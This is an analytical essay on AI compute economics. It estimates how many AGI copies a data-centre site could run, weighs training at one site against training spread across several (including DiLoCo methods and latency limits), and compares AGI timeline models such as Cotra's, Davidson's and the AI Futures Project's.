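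The following table uses 10 tokens a second per worker and assumes that longer requests slow every model by the same factor.

| Site and model | 8,000 input tokens | 25,000 input tokens | 128,000 input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt, ten times as costly as Kimi | 26 million | 7.7 million | 640,000 |
| Worked example, ten times as costly as Kimi | 870 million | 260 million | 22 million |
| Worked example, 41 trillion parameters, all active | 6.8 million | 2 million | 170,000 |

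The workday method gives 2.4 million to 28 million workers for the gigawatt site with the model that needs more compute. If Kimi itself is included, the estimates for the same site range from 640,000 to 280 million, depending on how much compute the model needs, how long its requests are and how a worker is defined.

The worked example's 39 million H100-equivalents correspond to about 217,000 GB200 racks. The last row assumes a model with 41 trillion parameters, the size implied by a 2e29 FLOP training run at 20 tokens per parameter. If all the parameters were active for every token, each token would take about 1,300 times as much arithmetic as Kimi's. At 4 bits each, the weights alone would take up 20 terabytes, more than a GB200 rack can hold.

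A developer who plans to run millions of copies would avoid a model that takes a lot of computing to run. It could train a smaller model on more data, or one that activates only a small share of its parameters for each token. Either choice can make training less efficient or require more data, but it saves computing every time the model runs. Two developers with the same training budget could therefore end up with numbers of copies that differ by a factor of 100, and the size of the training run alone is not enough to tell which number is more likely.

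A higher cost per token also overstates the loss if the better model needs fewer tokens. Claude Mythos costs about five times as much per token as Anthropic's Opus models, but SemiAnalysis says it can solve the same problem with fewer tokens, which cancels much of the difference. If it needed a third as many, the cost per task would rise by about two thirds. Cost per completed task is a better basis for counting workers than cost per token, but developers rarely publish it for work that lasts days.

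### Supply, demand and the shortage

If the world's capacity to run agents keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, it will be 97 times as large after three years. Peak computing capacity, growing 2.6-fold a year, would be 18 times as large. Which rate is used affects the estimate as much as most assumptions about the model do.

Agents need memory bandwidth and fast links between chips, and newer racks have much more of both. In Nvidia's results, a GB300 chip served 41 times as many agents as an older H200, although chips of the GB300's generation do only about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H200. Part of the gap comes from better tuning. Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself, while Nvidia submitted the GB300 configuration, and new software was improving the results almost daily.

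This evidence does not justify extending 4.6-fold growth for many years, because the move from single servers to 72-chip racks happens once and software tuning has limits. Epoch AI projected in May that arithmetic capacity would grow 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, and that the slower of the two would eventually determine growth in output. Its long-run estimate of output growth for a fixed model is therefore 3.4-fold a year.

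Demand is growing even faster. Google was processing about 1.2 billion tokens a second in May 2026, and the newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both had grown roughly tenfold in a year. These totals include input tokens, so they overstate how much new text the models write.

Epoch AI also estimated that the software engineers who use AI daily, about 47% of some 30 million, would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second if they all used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. The GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 could supply 500 million tokens a second at the longest context length, so coding alone could use up their capacity for long sessions. Some of the heaviest users are AI researchers. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling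 about every month.

If demand grows tenfold each year and supply 4.6-fold, the ratio of demand to supply grows by a factor of about 2.2 each year. Prices would rise until some users gave up or moved to smaller models, so demand would not outgrow supply indefinitely. But a developer that reaches AGI during a shortage would have few idle chips to run it on, and each AGI worker would take computing power from a paying customer or a research project.

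However, token use is a poor measure of work done. Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 24 million per employee per day. At 30 million tokens per AI workday, that is nearly a full workday each. According to SemiAnalysis, some were competing for places in an internal ranking and had agents do research for hours just to use up tokens. The top user consumed about 280 billion tokens in the month. At 7 million to 30 million tokens per workday, that is equivalent to 300 to 1,300 AI workers, but the employee clearly did not produce that much work.

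### Copies and people

All these figures measure only capacity. There are several reasons to doubt that a million copies would be worth a million skilled people.

Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% get past both. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses exactly the same errors, 10% still get through, however many more copies are added. Human organisations benefit from differences in training and experience that identical copies lack.

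A developer can reduce shared blind spots by giving the copies different instructions and tools, or by running several models trained in different ways. Tests can also catch errors without relying on another copy's judgement, for example when a program fails to run or a proof checker rejects a proof. Shared blind spots are therefore a smaller obstacle in software and mathematics than in strategy, where a mistake might not show for years. Even in strategy, the copies would be useful for the many tasks the model does reliably.

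A reasoning model produces many intermediate tokens before it replies, which improves its answers but takes more computing per task. The first AGI may reach human level only by reasoning at great length, trying several approaches and checking them all. If it used 100 times as many tokens as the table assumes, the number of workers in the worked example would fall from 22 million to 220,000.

Long reasoning could let a developer reach AGI sooner, with a smaller training run, but the site would then run fewer copies. A forecaster who uses long reasoning to justify an early date should therefore not assume as many copies as the site could run of a model that answers immediately.

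The first system would plausibly not stay this inefficient for long. Its developer could train a later model on the successful solutions so that it reached them more directly, and the AGI could help find ways to save computing. The computing needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen quickly in the past, but developers have often used such savings to take on harder tasks. An estimate for the first month after AGI should use the inefficient version, while an estimate for two years later can allow for improvement.

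Much valuable work involves waiting for an experiment, a manager's approval or a customer's decision, and faster thinking does not shorten the wait. Suppose a research project takes ten months, seven of thinking and three of waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking 50 times as fast, the project takes a little over three months. Running more copies of the AI would barely change that, because almost all the remaining time is waiting.

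Waiting reduces what each copy achieves but not necessarily how many copies a site can run. A waiting copy does no arithmetic, so the chips can serve another one. Coding agents, for example, often pause while a tool runs. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* sets these pauses at a median of about one second and a maximum of five. For a wait of several weeks, an operator could save the agent's notes, delete its cache and rebuild the cache later. A large population of copies can also pursue many projects at once, but only if there are enough laboratories and people for all of them.

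AI research is a special case because its experiments need the same kind of chips that run the AI researchers. A site that uses all its chips to run researchers has none left to test their ideas. Even 170,000 copies would probably outnumber the people who now do frontier AI research, so the developer would more likely be short of experiments than of researchers. It might then run fewer copies than it could and leave most of the chips for experiments.

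**Other uses of the site.** The estimates so far assume that the developer gives the whole site to AGI workers, but it will also have customers to serve and new models to train. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to neither inference nor final training runs. If AGI workers got a fifth of the site in the worked example, their number would fall from 22 million to 4.4 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents a data tool that shows how five leading developers now split their computing between research, training and inference.

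This deduction is easy to overdo. An estimate of how much work the site does should include the AGI workers that customers rent. An estimate of how many copies the developer can direct towards a single goal, which a government worried about a "country of geniuses" might want, should leave them out. The developer could also move chips from customers to its own projects if it expected to gain more that way, though it would have to break contracts and give up the revenue that pays for the site.

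## Whether the computing has to be in one place

It may take until 2029 to 2031 for any single site to hold 39 million H100-equivalents, but one developer could have that many sooner across all its sites. OpenAI used about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If its total keeps growing fourfold a year, it will pass 39 million in spring 2028, more than a year before the largest site does on its fitted trend. Whether chips at different sites can share the worked example's training run depends on how much data they have to exchange and how often.

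### Why training has favoured one site

Developers usually train large models synchronously. Each chip processes part of a batch of data and calculates how to change the model's parameters to improve its predictions on that part. The chips then combine these changes into one update and apply it before starting the next batch, so the faster chips have to wait for the slowest.

Developers divide the work in several ways at once. In data parallelism, complete copies of the model process different parts of each batch and exchange updates once per batch. In tensor parallelism, several chips split each layer and must exchange results at every layer. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips, each of which passes its results to the next.

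Chips in the same building can exchange data in microseconds. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km one way through optical fibre. If a model with 100 layers had to send results that far four times per layer, the chips would wait two seconds for every update. With data parallelism, they would wait for only one exchange per batch. A developer that trains across several sites therefore keeps at least one complete copy of the model at each.

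Synchronous training also makes large clusters fragile, even in one place. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper, simulates 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, an assumption the team considers aggressive. At that rate, a chip fails every 26 seconds. Ordinary synchronous training did useful work only 27% of the time, or 58% if it could drop failed chips and continue with the rest. With the same failure rate, one of the 10 million chips in the worked example would fail every three seconds.

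### The latency limit

A training run has a minimum duration however many chips it uses, because some steps have to follow one another. The model cannot start on a batch until it has learned from the last one, and each layer needs the output of the layer before. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, used this to derive a limit on the size of a run:

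Training time ≥ number of updates × time per update = (20N ÷ b) × (4 × L × t)

N is the number of parameters, and 20N is the number of training tokens under the usual rule of 20 per parameter. b is the batch size, the number of tokens processed before each update, and L is the number of layers. In the simplified model, each layer takes two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and the equivalent of two more in the backward pass, which computes the corrections to the parameters. t is the shortest time for one multiplication, including the delay in passing on the result.

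Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds. Each update then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so about 2.2 billion updates fit into three months. That is enough to train a model with roughly 430 trillion parameters. Training it would take 2e31 FLOP, 100 times as much as the worked example.

Utilisation starts to fall long before a training run reaches the latency limit, where adding chips no longer speeds it up. As a developer spreads a run over more chips, each chip does smaller multiplications, and moving data begins to take longer than the arithmetic. Beyond that point, extra chips still speed up training, but each one adds less.

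| Assumption for a three-month run | Utilisation starts to fall at |
|---|---|
| H100s with 2024 networks | 2e28 FLOP |
| Links between all chips as fast as those inside a server | 4e29 FLOP |
| The same links, with a tenth of the delay | 5e31 FLOP |
| 2024 networks, with batch sizes that grow much faster | 3e33 FLOP |

Here, utilisation "starts to fall" when it drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. The worked example is at ten times the first threshold, so its 30% utilisation would be optimistic on H100s with 2024 networks. Racks that connect 72 chips with fast links move the first threshold some way towards the one in the second row.

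Batch size matters most, because the limit rises with its square. A larger batch makes each update more accurate, so training takes fewer updates, but beyond a "critical batch size" the extra accuracy helps little. Nobody knows how this critical size grows for very large models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it rises with the sixth root of the training computation, while researchers at DeepSeek found something closer to the cube root. This choice explains the difference between the first and last rows of the table. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the last row rather optimistic.

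Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed larger batches but also slower communication between chips, and estimated that latency would limit a nine-month run to between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP. On either estimate, latency alone would not prevent a 2e29 FLOP run at one site.

### Fast fibre between campuses

The most direct way to split a training run between sites is to keep it synchronous and build very fast links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt plan of this kind with 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near an existing gas power station with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fibre would connect them.

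The model in this plan has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for any token, and it trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Training takes about 5e28 FLOP, or 100 days at 30% utilisation. Epoch AI extrapolates a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs 1.8 million updates, each of which can take nearly five seconds.

Signals take 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. Sending the update, at 16 bits per parameter, takes another 190 milliseconds over links of 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Even if the chips were idle during these delays, training would take less than 5% longer. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost $410 million, around a thousandth of the cost of the site in the worked example.

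The conclusion depends heavily on the batch size. The next table shows the worked example, with 41 trillion parameters and 820 trillion tokens, on the same network. Each exchange takes about 0.13 seconds.

| Batch size | Number of updates | Computing time per update | Extra training time for exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million tokens | 205 million | 0.04 seconds | About 320% |
| 60 million tokens | 14 million | 0.63 seconds | 21% |
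| 700 million tokens | 1.2 million | 7.4 seconds | 2% |

The first row uses the batch size in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's calculation, and the second is close to the 63 million tokens DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The third is Epoch AI's 1.1 billion, scaled down to the smaller dataset. No published run has used a batch nearly that large, so 21% is a safer assumption than 2%. A developer could reduce the 21% with faster links or by sending the first parts of an update while the chips are still computing the rest.

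According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several buildings near each other. The longest-distance test Epoch AI describes is from May 2025, when Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 km apart. The test shows that the method works over this distance, but Epoch AI does not give the bandwidth used or the efficiency lost.

### Exchanging updates less often

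Slower links are enough if the sites exchange updates rarely. Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters and take five seconds to process each batch. One full update at 16 bits per parameter is 16 terabits. In the table, both sites stop computing while they exchange it.

| Link between the sites | Time to send one update | Extra training time, exchange at every step | Extra training time, exchange every 500 steps |
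|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 160 seconds | 3,200% | 6.4% |
| 50 terabits a second | 0.32 seconds | 6.4% | 0.01% |

Exchanging every 500 steps over the slower link works as well as exchanging at every step over the faster one. But the two copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and combining them may produce a worse model than training them together would.

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method from Google DeepMind, is designed to limit this damage. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps, then calculates how much each parameter has changed. The sites average these changes and apply the result to the shared model, adding some momentum from earlier rounds. This works much better than simply averaging the copies. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the update in pieces while training continues, so the link never has to carry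 all of it at once.

Both versions still make every site wait for the slowest. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes this wait. The sites send pieces of their models to a central program, which merges the pieces that have arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. If a site fails, the others continue, and the failed site catches up when it returns.

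*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. This was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronous training. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Models trained the two ways had average benchmark accuracies of 64.1% and 64.4%.

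The method could help even a developer with one giant site. In the simulation with 1.2 million unreliable chips, dividing them into eight independent groups kept 88% of the computing useful. The fairer comparison is with the 58% for a system that can drop failed chips, rather than the 27% for conventional training that Douillard uses.

Letting sites work independently can harm the model if their work is merged carelessly. The Google team trained a small model on two types of chip that ran at different speeds. When the program merged the work from each group of chips as soon as it arrived, no chip had to wait, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short pause to let slower groups join brought the score back to 37.0, still without leaving chips idle.

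These experiments are tiny compared with the worked example. One of the main tests in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3e22 FLOP. The worked example uses nearly 7 million times as much compute. The team used only thousands of real chips and simulated the failures of the rest.

There is some reason to expect the method to work at larger scale. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites a study which found that DiLoCo's results improve with model size and in some settings beat those of conventional training. The Google team saw no drop in performance in models of up to 9 billion parameters. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that most studies have compared how well the models predict text, and few have checked how they perform on tasks after fine-tuning.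 Google's benchmark results partly fill this gap, but not for models as large as those developers now sell.

*DiLoCoX* (2025) presents a system for training models with more than 100 billion parameters over slow links and claims a 357-fold increase in speed. The baseline is presumably conventional training over the same slow links, since splitting up a cluster could not make training hundreds of times faster.

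If the method did work for the worked example, the links would be easy to build. Google's test sent one 24th of the model at each step. Sending the same share of a 41-trillion-parameter model every 7.4 seconds would take about 3.7 terabits a second, which is about 1/1,600 of the capacity of the links in Epoch AI's plan. Ordinary internet connections would still not be enough, because this is about 700 times the bandwidth Google used between its regions.

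Some groups train models over the internet on chips that belong to many owners, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. Epoch AI finds that such training is growing about 20-fold a year and could technically work at the frontier, but that the groups doing it are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. This limit matters little for a company that already owns many large sites.

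### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Generating attempts at problems can take most of the computing, and each attempt is independent of the others. Remote sites only need to receive the latest parameters from time to time and send back the text and score of each attempt.

Sending the generated text between sites takes very little bandwidth. If half of the worked example's 2e29 FLOP went to generating attempts with a model of 41 trillion parameters, the sites would together produce about 140 million tokens a second, or 4.5 gigabits a second at 32 bits per token. Sending out the updated parameters is harder, because at 8 bits each they come to 328 terabits, which would take nearly an hour to send over a link of 100 gigabits a second. Remote sites would therefore often use a slightly old version of the model, and their attempts become less useful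 for training as that version ages.

Prime Intellect used widely scattered computers for the reinforcement learning of INTELLECT-2, the successor to INTELLECT-1. Large developers do not publish how they distribute this work, so there is no public test of how well it scales. Still, the more of its computing a developer puts into reinforcement learning and synthetic data, the less it needs a single site. Only the computers that update the parameters need fast connections, and in this case a site for them could be half the size of the full site or less.

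### Running the finished model

Running a finished model requires even less contact between sites. The racks that run one copy need fast links to each other, but different copies share no updates, so each site can serve users on its own once it has loaded the parameters.

Copies that work together have to exchange messages, but these are small. If 10 million copies each wrote 10 tokens a second and sent everything to another site, the traffic would be 3.2 gigabits a second. Amodei's "country of geniuses" could therefore be spread across dozens of data centres and still work as one organisation. Moving a copy mid-task takes longer than sending messages, because its cache may hold several gigabytes, so an operator would normally keep each task at one site.

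Being closer to users is usually a weak reason to spread copies out. Epoch AI estimates that spreading sites across the eastern United States would save at most 25 milliseconds, while models often take seconds to start answering. Signals take about a tenth of a second to travel to a user 10,000 km away and back. That delay matters for live speech or controlling a machine, but hardly at all for an agent that works for hours.

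Resilience is a better reason to spread copies of the model across several sites. If one site serves everyone, a power failure, fire or court order can stop all the copies at once. Using several sites also lets the developer use whatever power is available in each region, and it can start immediately because running a model at many sites requires no new research.

### Concentrating or dispersing

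Training is still simpler on a single campus. Long links can fail, and engineers have to coordinate software, backups and repairs between sites. Each site needs its own permits, staff and building materials, and fibre that crosses state borders needs permits too. The buildings on a large campus can share one maintenance team, one gas pipeline and one set of spare turbines.

One large site also allows a wider choice of training methods. Any method that works across distant sites works on one campus, but the reverse is not true. A developer that builds 23 small sites is betting that training will not come to depend on more frequent exchanges in the years it takes to build them.

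Security is another reason to train in one place. All the methods that split training between sites put a complete copy of the model at each site, so a thief needs to break into only the least protected one. A developer with a single site has fewer entrances to guard and fewer employees to trust. The developer loses much of this advantage once it runs the finished model at many sites, but by then the model may no longer be its most valuable secret.

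The main reason to spread the computing across several sites is that it is hard to supply more than a few gigawatts of power to one site. The highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the US grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres that agreed to cut their use for 22 hours a year, but this capacity is scattered across the country. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months. Utilities also prefer several smaller customers, because a 10-gigawatt site that closed would leave them with power lines nobody else needs.

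Dispersal also makes expansion easier. A developer can add a site wherever it finds power, and Decoupled DiLoCo lets it combine chips of different generations. In one of Google's experiments, four groups of chips trained a model, and twelve more groups joined them for half of the total computing. Training took 62% of the time the four groups would have needed alone, compared with 80% for the conventional method, and the model was as good.

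Companies are both concentrating their computing and planning to spread it across regions. SpaceX is concentrating chips around Memphis, and Crusoe, a data-centre developer, says its 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts. Google has clustered its largest AI data centres in two regions, according to SemiAnalysis. Microsoft plans a network of large sites in different regions that can train models together. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis puts Microsoft's contracts with fibre companies at more than $10 billion. That is far more than the $410 million in Epoch AI's plan, although Microsoft's fibre presumably carries other traffic too.

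Low-communication training is at an earlier stage. In July 2026, *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) still described Google's use of idle chips across its data centres as research. A frontier run in the next few years is therefore more likely to link a few large campuses with fast fibre.

Epoch AI expects companies to secure the largest sites they can and to split a training run only when they have to. It thinks they will prefer several sites for anything above 10 gigawatts, each with between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts. The worked example is close to that threshold, needing 8 to 12 gigawatts of IT power at the end of 2030. Four to six campuses of the size Fairwater Wisconsin is due to reach in 2028 would supply enough.

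## From growth in computing to a date

The estimates so far give a date for a site or a training run of a chosen size. To get a date for AGI, a forecaster must also estimate how much computation AGI requires and how fast computing and algorithms will improve. Because the requirement is very uncertain, most models give a probability for each year instead of a single date. The models differ mainly in whether they include AI speeding up its own development.

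### Cotra's method

Cotra's 2020 model finds the largest training run a developer could afford in each year, then asks how likely that run is to be enough:

P(transformative AI by year t) = P(requirement ≤ spending × FLOP per dollar × efficiency gain since 2020)

Cotra measures the training requirement in FLOP, assuming 2020 algorithms, and its distribution is the weighted mix of her anchors. Epoch AI lists the three trends that determine when a training run of that size becomes affordable. Algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. The price of computing halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen about a millionfold. Spending on a training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, or roughly $300 billion for the United States today.

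Together these rates make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year, so if transformative AI needs ten times as much compute, it arrives about two and a half years later. The model gives an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra thinks it overstates the chance of transformative AI by early dates, because it leaves out bottlenecks such as regulation. She thinks it understates the chance by late dates, because researchers will probably have found other routes by then.

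She soon moved her own forecast earlier, partly because she had come to think that automating AI research alone would be enough to transform the world. A comparison by Epoch AI lists her 2022 estimate as 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050, with a median of 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces most of the error in Cotra's model to one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithms improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI later estimated 200%. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 4,000. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computing needed for a fixed score fell 44-fold in seven years. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, and said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

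The anchors attracted most of the criticism but mattered less than the growth trends. Astral Codex Ten finds that the estimates barely change if the model keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours to days. But Cotra treated the growth trends as single values instead of ranges, so her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

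### Davidson's feedback loop

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, uses Cotra's distribution of requirements but lets AI speed up the research that leads to AGI. Its central equation is:

Effective compute of the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Each of the three factors depends on how much people invest and how much of the work AI can already do. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more of the tasks in software research, chip research and the wider economy. Algorithms and chips then improve faster, and the economy grows, which makes more money available for training.

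Davidson's best guess is that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as an AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. He considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He expects effective compute to grow, without any help from AI, about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold a year once the largest training run can no longer take a bigger share of the world's AI chips.

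| Davidson's calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple model, no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model, no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model, with AI speeding up research | 5 |
| Median when all inputs vary | 3 |

The full model is slower than the simple one at first because it includes more bottlenecks. Help from AI then cuts the time by more than half. When all inputs vary, 80% of the results lie between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

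Davidson's median date for AGI is 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's model, partly because of research automation. He also allows more spending on the largest run, and assumes that developers could use enormous amounts of computing to run models and so automate work sooner. He leaves out shortages of data and the time companies take to deploy new systems, both of which would make the date later.

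In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's newer figures and got AGI in about 2030, as Astral Codex Ten reports. Faster growth alone moved the date only to late 2034. Crox also cut the compute requirement from 1e36 FLOP to about 1e32, because he judged that AI could already automate 1% to 10% of AI research tasks. A different judgement about the AI systems of 2024 would therefore have moved his date by years.

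### Extrapolating coding ability

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, builds on both models but uses measurements of current AI instead of the brain. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces this line of work back to Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010. The project's first milestone is the Automated Coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

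The first version of the model set the effective compute needed for this milestone by extrapolating time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. But nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project therefore added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Its simplest form is:

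Uplift in t months − 1 = (uplift now − 1) × 2^(t ÷ doubling time)

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, puts uplift at 2 today, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The next table changes one of his inputs at a time.

| Inputs | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
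| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | September 2028 |
| Uplift of 1.2 today | May 2029 |
| Uplift of 1.04 today | April 2030 |

The present value of uplift matters most and should be the easiest to measure, but estimates differ. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, it rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. A study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR believes its figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but this affects the doubling time only if their bias is changing.

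A reader of the update raised the more basic objection that AI could make engineers 20 times as fast and still achieve nothing without them. The project's full model does not answer this objection, because it assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task.

The project's third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index, a gain that takes about a year. All three methods give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident in them. However, the same people chose the inputs for each method, and the project acknowledges that they may have leaned towards their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent.

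After the Automated Coder, the model simulates how AI takes over the rest of AI research. This depends on computing for experiments and on "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. The end point is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher standard than AGI as defined here. The August version also accounts for the time needed to train a new model before better algorithms become useful, which makes very rapid progress after the Automated Coder less likely.

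The forecasts have moved in both directions. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and it moved slightly earlier again in August. When the older *AI 2027* model gave December 2028 for a similar but somewhat stronger milestone, Eli Lifland's own median was 2030. He now considers 2030 the better of the two estimates, and he still adds time to the new model's forecast to account for its flaws. The new model gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which Brendan Halstead lowers to 60%.

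The project also compares events with *AI 2027* and finds that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's speed, and in early 2028 at 60%. All these dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a prediction would also have to allow for regulation, voluntary pauses and moratoriums on data centres.

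### A simplified calculation

Without feedback from AI, the date follows from a single formula:

Years until AGI = log(requirement ÷ largest run) ÷ log(growth in computing × growth in efficiency)

The requirement and the largest training run must both be measured in FLOP, assuming the same year's algorithms. The starting point is again Grok 4, at 5e26 FLOP in July 2025. In the fast case, computing grows 4.5-fold and efficiency threefold each year, as estimated in earlier steps. In the slow case, computing grows 2.3-fold each year, like the world's installed capacity, and efficiency doubles.

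The two middle columns show fast growth until the end of 2028. After that, spending stays flat in both, so computing grows only 1.3-fold a year, as the same money buys more of it. Efficiency keeps tripling each year in one column and slows to 1.3-fold a year in the other.

| Requirement, compared with Grok 4 | Fast throughout | Computing slows after 2028 | Both slow after 2028 | Slow throughout |
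|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | April 2027 | April 2027 | April 2027 | July 2028 |
| 10,000 times | January 2029 | January 2029 | March 2029 | July 2031 |
| 1 million times | October 2030 | June 2032 | December 2037 | July 2034 |
| 100 million times | July 2032 | November 2035 | September 2046 | July 2037 |

For comparison, Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is about 140,000 times Grok 4, if efficiency has tripled every year since 2020.

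The computing requirement affects the date most because it is so uncertain. In the fast case, each factor of ten adds less than 11 months, but Cotra's anchors range from 1e28 to 1e41 FLOP, a span of 13 factors of ten, or about 11.5 years. If a developer has already completed a run twice the size of Grok 4 with the same algorithms, the date for the 10,000-fold requirement is only three months earlier. Slower growth in computing (2.3-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold) delays that date by 15 months, and slower growth in efficiency (2-fold a year instead of 3-fold) delays it by eight.

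Growth rates matter more the further away the target is. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) makes the same point about time horizons. In its example, a model with a horizon of 39 minutes is about eight doublings away from one month. At the past rate of one doubling every 218 days, that takes 4.8 years. Halving the doubling time would shorten this by 2.4 years, while starting from twice the horizon would shorten it by only seven months.

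A forecast about a single site should assume that computing grows no faster than the largest site does. Using 3.3-fold growth instead of 4.5-fold delays the date of a 10,000-fold increase from January to July 2029.

### Why the yearly chance may peak

Growth in computing since 2010 has depended on growth in spending, and spending cannot grow faster than the economy for long. Colossus 2 cost about $36 billion. If the cost of the largest site rose 2.4-fold a year, as the cost of training runs has, it would reach about $210 billion in mid-2028 and $1.2 trillion in mid-2030. Analysts expect the five largest investors in data centres to spend a total of about $1.2 trillion on all their sites in 2027.

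Cautious lenders, a limited supply of chips and longer lead times for power could all slow growth in computing at about the same time, though that growth will not stop on a particular date.

Once spending levels off, the amount of computing can grow only because computing gets cheaper. A thousandfold increase takes about four and a half years at 4.5-fold growth a year, but 26 years at the 1.3-fold growth that comes from cheaper computing alone. Even 1.3-fold may be too high, because chip companies pay for research out of sales that would no longer be growing. But competition could reduce the profit margins on AI chips, which would give buyers a one-time increase in computing for the same money.

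Slower growth also lowers the chance of AGI in any given year. Suppose a forecaster thinks the effective compute needed for AGI is equally likely to fall anywhere across ten orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, developers cover 11% of that range each year, so the yearly chance of reaching AGI is 11%. If growth in computing falls to 1.3-fold a year, the yearly chance falls to 6%, or to 2% if efficiency gains slow as well. AGI is therefore more likely to arrive in a given year before the slowdown than in one after it, even if the forecaster has no particular reason to think AGI is close.

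Cotra's 2022 forecast puts 35 percentage points of probability on the 2030s but only 10 on the 2040s. The AI Futures Project assumes that growth in computing and research staff will slow in later years, which spreads its later dates over a longer period.

If AGI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, forecasters should not simply shift the same distribution a few years later, because the years ahead would add much less computing than the years just past.

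### Delays in years

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a slowdown would delay progress in time horizons. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective training compute. They also assume that algorithms improve only through experiments, which take computing too:

Growth in algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth in computing for experiments

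Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a developer's computing, time horizons grow in proportion to computing, so halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of time horizons.

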